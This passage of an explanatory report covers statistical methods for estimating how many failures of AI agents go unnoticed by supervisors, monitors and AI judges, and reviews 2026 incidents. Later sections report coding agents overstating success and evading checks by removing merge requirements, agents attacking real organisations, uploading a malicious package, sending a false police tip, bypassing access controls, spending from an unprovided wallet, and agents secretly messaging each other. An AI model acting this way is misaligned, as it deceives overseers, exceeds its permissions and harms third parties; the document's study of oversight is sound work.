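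Suppose reviewer A finds 30 failures, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. A found 18 of B's 24 failures, which suggests that A catches 18/24 = 75% of all failures. If A's 30 finds are 75% of the total, the total is 30/0.75 = 40. Starting from B gives the same answer, since B found 18 of A's 30 failures, or 60%, and 24/0.60 is also 40. In general, if A finds n₁ failures, B finds n₂ and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

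N = n₁n₂ / m.

The two reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different failures, so they both missed about four.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, the simplest capture-recapture method biologists use to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, and the share of marked fish in a later catch indicates how much of the population they caught the first time. Planted failures serve as the marked fish, except that the team adds them instead of catching them first.

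The estimate is imprecise when the lists are short. The 95% interval for A's detection rate runs from 0.55 to 0.88, which corresponds to a total of 34 to 54 failures. Since the reviewers found 36, the realistic range is 36 to 54.

False findings raise the estimate. If each reviewer also lists six things that aren't failures, and none of these match, the formula gives 36 × 30/18 = 60 instead of 40. Someone has to check both lists against the reference standard before applying the formula. The estimate also rises if two descriptions of the same event aren't matched.

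Both reviewers also need to judge the work against the same facts. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to score agents on everyday tasks such as shopping and travel planning, partly by checking the agents' claims against live web pages. When the judge scored the same work again 30 days later, the average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4% because prices and other details on the pages had changed. A second reviewer who starts a month after the first may find failures that didn't exist when the agent did the work.

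### Shared blind spots

The formula assumes that A is as likely to catch a failure that B missed as one that B caught. This is rarely true, because some failures are hard for any reviewer to find. Suppose the reviewers work independently and there are 60 easy failures, of which each reviewer finds 90%, and 40 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Their expected findings are as follows.

| | Number | Found by each | Found by both | Missed by both |
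|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy failures | 60 | 54 | 48.6 | 0.6 |
| Hard failures | 40 | 4 | 0.4 | 32.4 |
| All failures | 100 | 58 | 49 | 33 |

The formula gives 58 × 58/49, or about 69 failures instead of 100. The reviewers found 67 between them, so they appear to have missed about two when they really missed 33. Applying the formula to each row separately would give the correct totals of 60 and 40, but that requires sorting the failures by difficulty. Also, about two-thirds of the time the reviewers would have no hard failure in common, and the formula would divide by zero.

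For two reviewers who each catch a share p of failures, let ρ be the correlation between their catches, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they catch exactly the same failures. The share that both catch is p² + ρp(1 − p), so the expected estimate is roughly

N × p / [p + ρ(1 − p)].

In the example, p is 0.58 and ρ is 0.63. That may seem extreme, but measurements of AI judges come close to it.

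Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared AI models that had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. When a leading model was paired with a smaller open-weight model (one that anyone can download), the average correlation was only 0.07. The table applies these correlations to two reviewers who each catch half of 100 failures.

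| ρ | Missed by both | Estimated total | Apparently missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.07 | 27 | 93 | 20 |
| 0.56 | 39 | 64 | 3 |

The last two rows are only an illustration, because choosing between two responses is a different task from finding failures in an agent's work. But other studies have found similar dependence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

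Kim and colleagues also found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially ones from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. An AI reviewer may therefore share blind spots with the agent as well as the other reviewer.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli estimated that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about the items, explained only 7 to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

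The planted errors in psychology papers also suggest that detection systems tend to miss the same errors. Seven of the 100 errors escaped all 11 systems. If the systems had missed errors independently at the rates Litvak reports, the chance of any given error escaping all of them would have been about 1 in 6,500.

A second reviewer is more likely to see what the first one missed if the two are of different kinds. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes experiments run by a person and several AI agents. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. But using different technology doesn't guarantee that reviewers' errors will be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated with those of a different kind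 of AI judge.

The estimate can also be too high if two reviewers specialise in different failures. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human and AI reviewers of scientific papers mostly commented on different paragraphs. Such a pair will find more problems together, but their small overlap raises the formula's estimate of how many failures remain. The overlap might be small because each reviewer catches nearly everything in their own area and little outside it.

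Planted failures can help to distinguish these cases. If both reviewers see the same 40 planted failures, the team can count how many they both miss and compare this with what independence would predict. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim recommend a similar check on AI judges, using a small set of examples with trusted answers. Independence isn't strictly necessary if one reviewer has the same chance of catching every failure, easy or hard, because that reviewer's finds are then a fair sample on which to test the other. A thorough check of randomly chosen sessions comes close to meeting this condition.

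### OpenAI's monitor and its employees' reports

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its employees use. An automated monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported, and others that they had not. This compares two reviewers, the monitor and the employees. The table shows what we can conclude from the comparison if we count only flags and reports of genuine failures.

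| | Reported by employees | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | a | b |
| Not flagged | 0 | d |

The comparison is most informative about the human reports. If any of the additional flags were genuine, the reports were incomplete, and employees reported at most a/(a + b) of the failures. With 10 reports, that is at most 10% if there were 90 additional genuine flags and at most 83% if there were two. The share is lower if d is above zero.

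These are reporting rates, so they can't be used as the p of an intervention log. If an employee noticed a failure and stopped the agent without telling anyone, the intervention would appear in a log but not among the reports.

The monitor's perfect score is harder to interpret. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives a(a + b)/a = a + b, which implies that the monitor missed nothing, but it gives this result whenever one list contains all of the other. The strength of the evidence depends first on the number of reports. With only three reports, a monitor that catches 37% of such failures would still have a 5% chance of flagging all of them. With 30, the same reasoning would rule out detection rates below about 90%, and with 300, rates below 99%.

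Even 300 reports would show only that the monitor catches the kinds of failure that employees notice and report. Suppose there were 20 obvious failures and 80 subtle ones. The monitor flags all the obvious ones and 20 of the subtle ones, while employees report only 10 of the obvious ones. The monitor has flagged every reported failure and 30 others. The formula would therefore estimate that there were 40 failures, that the monitor caught them all, and that employees reported a quarter of them. In fact, there were 100 failures, of which the monitor caught 40% and employees reported 10%.

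Estimating either rate would require a and b, counted after someone had checked the flags and reports against the same standard, and the number of interactions that both the monitor and the employees could have caught. Separate counts for each type of failure would help, as would knowing whether employees reported failures before learning what the monitor had flagged. The number of planted failures that the monitor and the employees each caught would show whether they tend to miss the same things. To find d, someone would have to examine interactions that the monitor didn't flag and nobody reported.

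## Auditing work that drew no intervention and correcting the count

The most direct way to find out how many failures a supervisor missed is to review sessions in which nobody intervened. Such an audit covers the agent's own mistakes instead of planted ones, and unlike an estimate based on the overlap between two reviewers, it doesn't require the reviewers to have different blind spots. However, it takes a lot of work, because nearly every session the auditors read will be sound.

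### How to run a random audit

1. Write down the reference standard before anyone opens a session.
2. List every session in the period. Sessions that users abandoned or ran with automatic approval belong on the list too.
3. Draw a random sample from the sessions that had no genuine intervention. A session with only a false intervention counts as one of these.
4. Hide the log from the auditors, who may accept work more readily if they know the supervisor accepted it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own labelling form, which displayed an AI judge's verdict to the people checking it. Mixing in some sessions that did draw an intervention, cut off just before it, keeps the auditors from guessing.
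5. Review each session closely. Auditors should open the files the agent changed and trace the effects of its commands, because the supervisor's screen may not have shown them.
6. Multiply each finding by the number of sessions it stands for.

Suppose a supervisor oversaw 10,000 sessions, and 40 of them had genuine interventions. Auditors review 500 of the other 9,960 and find that five of them contain a failure. Each audited session represents about 20 of the 9,960, so the supervisor missed about 9,960 × 5/500 ≈ 100 failures, if no session contains more than one. The estimate of p is 40/(40 + 100), or about 0.29.

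Because the audit found only five failures, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 32 to 231 missed failures, or a p of 0.15 to 0.55. If the auditors reviewed 2,000 sessions and found 20 failures, the interval for p would narrow to 0.21 to 0.40. If they reviewed 500 and found none, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be about 60 missed failures, so p could be as low as 0.40.

These ranges are valid only because the team drew the sessions at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what audited cases prove from what the sampling method makes likely. Finding five failures in 500 sessions proves only that the supervisor missed between 5 and 9,465, because nobody has read the remaining 9,460. If the team had picked the 500 sessions for convenience, it would have no basis for the narrower range.

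The 40 sessions with a genuine intervention also need an audit, because a supervisor who catches one failure can miss others, as the developer did in the invoice session. A team that counts failures instead of sessions should add any missed failures the auditors find in those 40 to its total.

Auditors miss failures too. If they catch only 80% of the failures in the sessions they read, the estimated number missed rises from 100 to about 125, and p falls to 0.24. Even 80% may be too high. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, and had two people label 80 conversations without seeing the automated verdicts. The first flagged 15 defects and the second flagged 9, with 8 in common. This overlap suggests that the first caught about 89% of defects and the second about 53%, but both figures are too high if some defects were hard for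 both people to see.

Auditors can also report failures that aren't there. If they did this in one of every 200 sessions without a failure, about half of the five findings would be wrong. A second person should therefore check each finding, which takes little time when there are only five.

### Why checking only the interventions cannot reveal p

Some teams review only the sessions in which somebody intervened. They can learn how many interventions were justified, but they can't estimate p this way. The supervisor stepped in during every failing session they confirm, so the supervisor will seem to have caught 100% of failures, even if the true figure is 29%.

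Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually give the definitive test to patients whose screening result was abnormal, so they rarely discover the cases that screening missed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
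|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling up each row changes this to 67 of 117, or 57%. Begg and Greenes proposed this correction, which uses the same arithmetic as the audit. It assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. A team auditing agents would break this assumption by adding sessions with customer complaints to its random sample, so it should count failures from those sessions separately.

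The correction is unstable when the check finds few missed cases. If the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cancers, the corrected figure would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected detection rate of 100% because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the rate to 70%. A heart-scan study with 32 missed cases reported 65%, and finding 40 would have lowered this only to 62%. Precision therefore depends mostly on how many missed failures the auditors find. In the agent example, the estimate of p would be 0.67 if an audit of 500 sessions found one missed failure, 0.50 if it found two and 0.29 if it found five.

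Verification bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. A related error is checking the two groups in different ways. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test can look better than it is when patients with positive results get a superior reference test than patients with negative results. A team that studied flagged sessions carefully and skimmed the rest would make the same mistake and find too few of the missed failures.

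### Choosing which sessions to audit

A simple random sample is the easiest to defend, but it yields few failures. If 1% of sessions contain a missed failure, a reviewer would need to audit about 2,000 sessions to find 20, which takes 1,000 hours at half an hour per session. At 0.1%, the reviewer would need to audit 20,000 sessions.

Simple random samples also reveal little about uncommon kinds of work. *ProxyGuard* (2026), a paper on auditing data releases, calculates that collecting 500 records from a group that makes up 2% of the population may require screening about 25,000. If 2% of an agent's sessions involve customer data, a random audit of 500 sessions will include about ten of them, too few to learn much about data leaks. When the software records which sessions used customer data, the team can sample those sessions separately without screening.

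Risk-weighted sampling applies this idea to all sessions. The team samples more of the sessions that seem likely to contain failures, such as long ones or those in which the agent deleted files. It then weights each result by one over that session's chance of selection, so that the risky sessions don't dominate the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. Pinterest uses risk scores only to choose which posts to sample, not to decide whether a post breaks the rules. It also adds a small constant to every score so that even the safest-looking posts have some chance of selection.

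The table below divides 500 audits three ways. It assumes that 960 of the 9,960 sessions are high-risk and contain 80 of the missed failures, while the other 9,000 contain 20.

| Method | High-risk sessions audited | Other sessions audited | Average number of failures found | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 48 | about 452 | 5 | 43 |
| Neyman allocation | 192 | 308 | 17 | 29 |
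| Mostly high-risk | 450 | 50 | 38 | 60 |

Neyman allocation is a standard rule that assigns audits to each group in proportion to its size multiplied by how much its results vary. Here it cuts the standard error by a third. Auditing mostly high-risk sessions finds the most failures but gives the least accurate total. Each of the 50 other sessions audited represents 180 sessions, so a single failure among them adds 180 to the estimate. A team that mainly wants to find failures to fix might still prefer this approach.

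Choi and colleagues also found that poor allocation makes estimates less accurate. They grouped a model's answers to test questions by its stated confidence, then estimated its overall accuracy from 200 checked answers. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when they checked the same number of answers from each group, and 2.5 when they sampled each group in proportion to its size. Neyman allocation did only slightly better, at 2.4. It helps more when failures are rare and concentrated, as in the table, where proportional sampling would have a standard error of 42.

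Neyman allocation requires the failure rate in each group, which is what the team is trying to learn. A two-stage audit estimates these rates from a small first sample and then allocates the remaining audits accordingly. But if the failure rate is 1%, a first sample of 100 sessions will contain only about one failure. A team that followed the rule mechanically would do no further audits in any group where it had found no failures, so each group needs a minimum number of audits. For a first audit, when nobody yet knows which sessions are risky, a simple random sample is probably better.

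### Correcting for missed failures and false interventions together

Within the audited period, a team can simply add the estimated missed failures to the genuine interventions. It needs a correction formula when it applies p to another period with similar work and the same supervisor. If nobody has separated genuine from false interventions in the new log, the formula has to handle both kinds of error. Let q be the share of sessions with an intervention. As before, π is the share with a failure and f is the rate of false interventions in sound sessions. Then

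q = pπ + f(1 − π),

and solving for π gives

π = (q − f)/(p − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Suppose p is 0.29, f is 0.02, and 238 of 10,000 sessions have an intervention. The formula gives (0.0238 − 0.02)/(0.29 − 0.02) ≈ 0.014, or about 141 sessions with a failure. Dividing 238 by p alone would give about 820, which is too high because most of these interventions are false.

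A small error in f changes the estimate substantially. If f were 0.022, the estimate would drop from 141 to 67, and if it were 0.024, the estimate would fall below zero. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about rare violations. If 0.1% of posts break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the flagged posts did not break the rule. Checking all 238 interventions individually would remove f from the calculation.

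The estimate of the failure rate λ also has to reflect the uncertainty in p. Suppose the next 10,000 sessions have 60 genuine interventions. If p is 0.29, λ is about 0.021 failures per session, and if p is between 0.15 and 0.55, λ is between 0.011 and 0.040. To include chance variation in the count of 60, a computer can draw plausible values of p and of the expected count, divide the expected count by p and by the 10,000 sessions, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results runs from about 0.010 to 0.042. Nearly all of that range comes from the uncertainty in p, so auditing more sessions would narrow it more than counting interventions over a longer period.

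Two precautions keep the interval from being too narrow. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) draws the detection rate from a probability distribution, so that a perfect rate in a small sample isn't treated as certain. With this method, a supervisor who noticed all ten planted failures would have a p between about 0.78 and 1. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples whole scientific papers when calculating its intervals, because results from the same paper are related. A team whose agent tends to fail repeatedly in the same project should resample whole projects for the same reason.

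### Corrections for imperfect AI judges

In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied the Rogan-Gladen estimate to AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other models. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. It would give a score of 60% to a model whose true accuracy is 50%, and 84% to one whose true accuracy is 90%. Lee and colleagues recommend estimating the judge's two error rates from answers that people have also graded, and they provide an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both those rates and the judge's score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out how the estimate behaves in large samples.

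According to Lee and colleagues, the correction still works on a new set of answers if the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on biology questions. One judge's p − f was about 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another, and the interval for the second included zero. Because the formula divides by p − f, a value of 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. A team should therefore measure a judge's error rates separately for each agent.

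The correction also fails when too few checked cases support it. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate depended on only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Zhang and colleagues found a case that no correction could fix. An automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. When the gate flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the gate's true detection rate. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so none of the notes counted. Similarly, a log that counts only presses of the stop button misses complaints made in chat.

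Even when the correction works, it may not save human effort. Choi and colleagues compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate an AI judge with the number needed to audit answers directly, for the same precision. Calibration needed fewer labels in only 6 of 56 combinations of judge and model on a set of text questions, and in none on a set with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, yet calibrating it took four times as many labels as a direct audit. Their formula is also based on an ideal mix of correct and incorrect examples, and doesn't include the effort of finding them.

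When failures are rare, whether a judge is worthwhile depends largely on its false alarm rate. Suppose 1.4% of sessions contain a failure and the judge catches 80% of them. By the same formula, if the judge wrongly flags 2% of sound sessions, calibrating it takes about 2.5 times as many labels as a direct audit. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, calibration takes less than a sixth as many labels as the audit, though collecting enough real failures to measure the 80% catch rate would still be slow.

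An alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts with the failure rate that people find in a random sample. It then adjusts that rate according to the difference between the judge's flag rate in the sample and its flag rate across all sessions. In Fiedler's simulations, this method was more reliable than the Rogan-Gladen estimate when the judge was poor. It requires human labels for each agent, which a team that has run a random audit already has.

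### Why one average p misleads

Suppose an agent has 100 minor failures and 5 severe ones. The supervisor catches 90% of the minor failures but only 10% of the severe ones, which are hard to see. The table shows the average results.

| Type | Failures | p | Log entries | Corrected with the average p | Corrected with its own p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 104 | 100 |
| Severe | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 |
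| All | 105 | 0.86 | 90.5 | 105 | 105 |

The average p gives the right total, so the error is easy to miss, but the corrected count leaves out almost all the severe failures. If a severe failure does 100 times as much harm as a minor one, the true harm is 600 units, but correcting with the average p gives about 162.

Correcting by type fixes this only on average. The log will contain no severe failures 59% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. A single severe entry gives an estimate of ten. When the log has no severe entries, the team should report an upper limit instead of zero, which the rule of three puts at 3/0.1 = 30 severe failures.

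A general audit won't help much either. If the supervisor missed 4.5 severe failures in 10,000 sessions, a random sample of 500 would contain about 0.2 of them on average. The team needs to identify the sessions where a severe failure was possible. If only 200 sessions had access to the live customer database, the auditors could read all of them.

In practice, detection rates can differ just as much by type of problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues studied sometimes caught problems visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language. It caught almost none that depended on earlier parts of the conversation, such as an agent losing track of which order the customer was confirming. Half of the 30 recurring problems that human reviewers identified belonged to categories that the judge's scoring form didn't include. The researchers tested a single ordering agent on simulated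 conversations weighted towards difficult cases, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

No correction can account for a type of failure that neither the supervisor nor the auditors can see, because both record zero however often it happens. For instance, auditors without access to the server that held the copied addresses would miss that leak just as the developer did. The team should list such failures as unmeasured and look for other evidence, such as the server's access records.

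### How often coding agents give a false impression of success

An agent that claims more success than it achieved gives its supervisor less reason to look for failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 by the AI research lab Transluce, estimates how often agents overstate their success. The lab studied 8,600 sessions, some from *SWE-chat* and some from its own use of coding agents.

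Transluce looked for overselling, which means telling the user that work is more complete or better tested than the evidence in the session supports. It also looked for monitor evasion, which means weakening a check on the agent's work without permission. In one session, the project's main branch required a reviewer's approval and a passing check before anyone could merge code. The agent told the user that the automated tests had passed and it was merging. It then removed both requirements, merged the code and put the requirements back.

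Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a written rubric. It recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether the decision was close, and whether the case was severe, meaning blatant or seriously harmful.

| Sessions | Behaviour | Number judged | Present | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat* | Overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| *SWE-chat* | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
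| Transluce | Overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

To validate the judge, Transluce ran it on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases it called severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set of human labels. Transluce then used a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenge each severe verdict, and people reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric.

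These checks mainly guard against cases the judge wrongly called severe. They reveal much less about severe cases the judge missed, which is the verification problem again. The rubric also barred the judge from calling a case severe when the evidence was unclear. The severe rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. If the judge caught half of the severe evasions and raised no false alarms, the true rate in the *SWE-chat* sessions would be 3.8%.

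The overall overselling rate of 34.7% could be too high or too low, because Transluce checked the milder cases less thoroughly and reports no error rates for the judge. If the judge catches 90% of overselling but also wrongly flags 10% of honest sessions, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the true rate is about 31%. If it wrongly flags 20% instead, the estimate is 21%.

The reference standard is also strict. A misleading claim counts even if the agent corrects it a few turns later, and evading a check counts even if the agent tells the user. Some users may not have minded such behavior. In one session, the agent repeatedly overrode the rules for merging code, and the user asked for more changes. But Transluce found it hard to detect agents misleading users by leaving something out, and the transcripts often didn't show how much a skipped test mattered.

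The rates also depend heavily on whose sessions they come from. One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasions, almost half, possibly because that user had set explicit review rules that the agents then broke. Many other sessions had no check to evade. The developers who volunteered their sessions for *SWE-chat* may not resemble other users, and the rates in Transluce's own sessions were far lower.

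Transluce didn't count how often users objected to the behaviour, so its rates can't be used to estimate p. The *SWE-chat* transcripts include both the agents' actions and the users' replies, so a follow-up could compare them. It could also estimate how many cases the judge missed by having people read a random sample of the sessions the judge didn't flag for severe evasion. If they read 300 of these roughly 4,900 sessions and found three cases, that would imply about 49 missed cases in total. The estimated rate would rise from 1.9% to 2.9%, with a 95% interval of about 2.1% to 4.7%.

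## What later searches of agent logs found in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI searched old records of their agents' work and found serious failures that nobody had stopped, some of them months old. Both searches began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and both companies looked for similar cases rather than auditing records at random. The number of failures they found therefore depended on where and how hard they looked, as well as on how often the agents had failed.

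### Anthropic's four incidents

The failures happened in capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which an agent breaks into a practice machine to retrieve hidden text. According to their prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the agents attacked real organisations. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours without a human turn, so an intervention log would have been empty. One agent tried to abandon its exercise, but a flaw in the set-up stopped it. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, that run ended only when the agent used up its computing budget.

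| Stage of the search | Records searched | Incidents known | Runs involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 23 | None | 0 | 0 |
| July | 141,006 evaluation runs | 3 | 6 |
| August | A set of transcripts left out in July | 4 | 7 |
| By September 9 | About 481 million transcripts | 4 | 7 |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the July search, which found all three incidents within a day of starting. The company then tried to contact the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the attacks, so waiting for complaints would not have revealed them.

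Incidents, runs and affected organisations are different units. Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation in the same exercise, so Anthropic counted them as one incident. In another incident, a single run uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic counted one affected organisation in that incident, a security company whose credentials the agent then used. If each of the 15 systems belonged to a different owner, the three incidents affected 17 parties.

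The July search missed the fourth incident, from January, because it left out some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. This is an example of truncation, since even a perfect reading of the transcripts it covered would have missed the incident. Anthropic found the omitted transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

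The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them in a second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The July search found one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the September scan found one per 120 million. The rate fell because the scan added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which this kind of failure was unlikely or impossible, not because the agents had become safer. The scan's first stage found no sign of internet access in 98% of those transcripts. A meaningful failure rate would divide incidents by only the number of runs with an open connection.

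### What finding the same four again shows

If the scan had been poor at recognising such incidents, it would probably have missed at least one of the four. A scan that caught each incident with probability 0.47 would still catch all four 5% of the time, so the usual 95% lower limit on its detection probability is 0.47. Even that may be generous. The incident with four runs was easier to find, because catching any one of them was enough. If the scan catches each run independently with probability s, it finds all four incidents with probability

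s³ × [1 − (1 − s)⁴],

which equals 5% when s is about 0.39.

Both limits wrongly treat the four incidents as a fair sample of what the scan was looking for. Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan, and all four came from exercises built by the same outside company. As with OpenAI's monitor, a capture-recapture estimate would imply that the scan had missed nothing. The result is good evidence that the scan can find more incidents like these, but weak evidence about serious failures of other kinds. For instance, an agent that damaged files on its own machine might leave no web address for the first stage to find.

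Settling the matter with a random audit of the transcripts that the first stage set aside would be impractical. If auditors read a million of those 472 million transcripts and found no incidents, the upper bound by the rule of three would still be about 1,400 incidents. Testing the scan with planted cases would be more practical. If Anthropic inserted 100 varied examples that the scan's designers had never seen, and the scan found them all, its probability of detecting similar failures would be at least 97% by the same rule.

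The restriction to "similar or greater severity" also matters. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of behaviour that the company considered much less severe. They included running commands on a server through a software flaw and submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In one case, an agent practising on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The agent sent the tip on July 18 and, according to the police, Anthropic discovered it on September 28 (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The police system had flagged the tip as spam.

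That discovery came 19 days after Anthropic published the results of its large scan. It doesn't contradict those results, because the company had claimed only that it found nothing else as serious. But it does show that "four incidents" was not the total number of times Claude did something unwanted on the internet.

METR's investigation could provide a more independent check. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it an initial eight weeks of access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR had not reported its findings when Anthropic published its September assessment. METR has also searched its own evaluations, and in August it said that an initial scan had produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). Anthropic's initial search missed one of the four incidents now known, so this result should carry limited weight until METR describes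 what the scan covered.

### OpenAI's growing count

OpenAI had its first warning well before its agents reached Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the earliest known message between the agents to May 12. The agents were supposed to work separately but left notes for one another in a system for storing software packages. In late May, an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant it was. Their team rebuilt the storage system, which happened to erase the messages, and by July 8 the agents had created a new message board. A security alert on July 19 led to a fuller investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

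Someone had looked at this failure, but the people who could have stopped it had not recognised what it was. The July 5 response might even be logged as an intervention, although it was prompted by an outage and left the main problem in place.

OpenAI then began a broader review, which covered about 50 petabytes of data in the autumn, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The published figures are counts of several different things.

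| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | 1 | Incident disclosed (Hugging Face) |
| September 17 | 6 | Further incidents, the first under a new disclosure policy |
| September 26 | More than 100 | Organisations notified |
| October 16 | 19 | Incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page |
| November 16 | 27 | Incidents made public, according to California |
| November 16 | More than 80 | Losses of control reported to investigators, according to California |

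The September and October incident counts come from two articles by Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) and the later *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) gives the date that the number of notifications applies to. The figures of 100 organisations in September and 19 incidents in October are consistent, because one incident can affect many organisations. The 50 petabytes can't be used as a measure of exposure, because we can't work out the number of runs from the volume of data.

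The last two figures come from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI, and no court has ruled on them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* stresses that 80 losses of control are not the same as 80 successful attacks. If the state is right, OpenAI knew about the other cases and had not published them, so most of the gap between 27 and 80 is not due to detection. The two figures may also be based on different definitions. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes a company spokesman who objected that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge.

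Better tools also raised the count. OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve its automated monitor's detection of similar behaviour, then ran the monitor on old records. If the original monitor caught 30% of such behaviour and the improved one catches 90%, the improved one will find three times as many cases in the same records. A chart that combined the old monitor's findings for spring with the new one's for autumn would show a rise even if the behaviour had not become more common.

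The four incidents published in October all happened in June, but OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September. In one incident, an agent got around the access controls of a government statistics website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An AI model that graded the agent's work accepted some of its answers and rejected others, but didn't consistently identify the behaviour as a problem. In another, on June 26, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it. California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

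### Reporting delay

When people take months to find failures, recent months look safer than they were. The next table lists five cases with known dates.

| Case | Occurred | Developer discovered it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |
| OpenAI agents' message board | From May 12 | Partly in late May, fully from July 19 | About 2 to 10 weeks |
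| Payment from a cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | 67 to 96 days |
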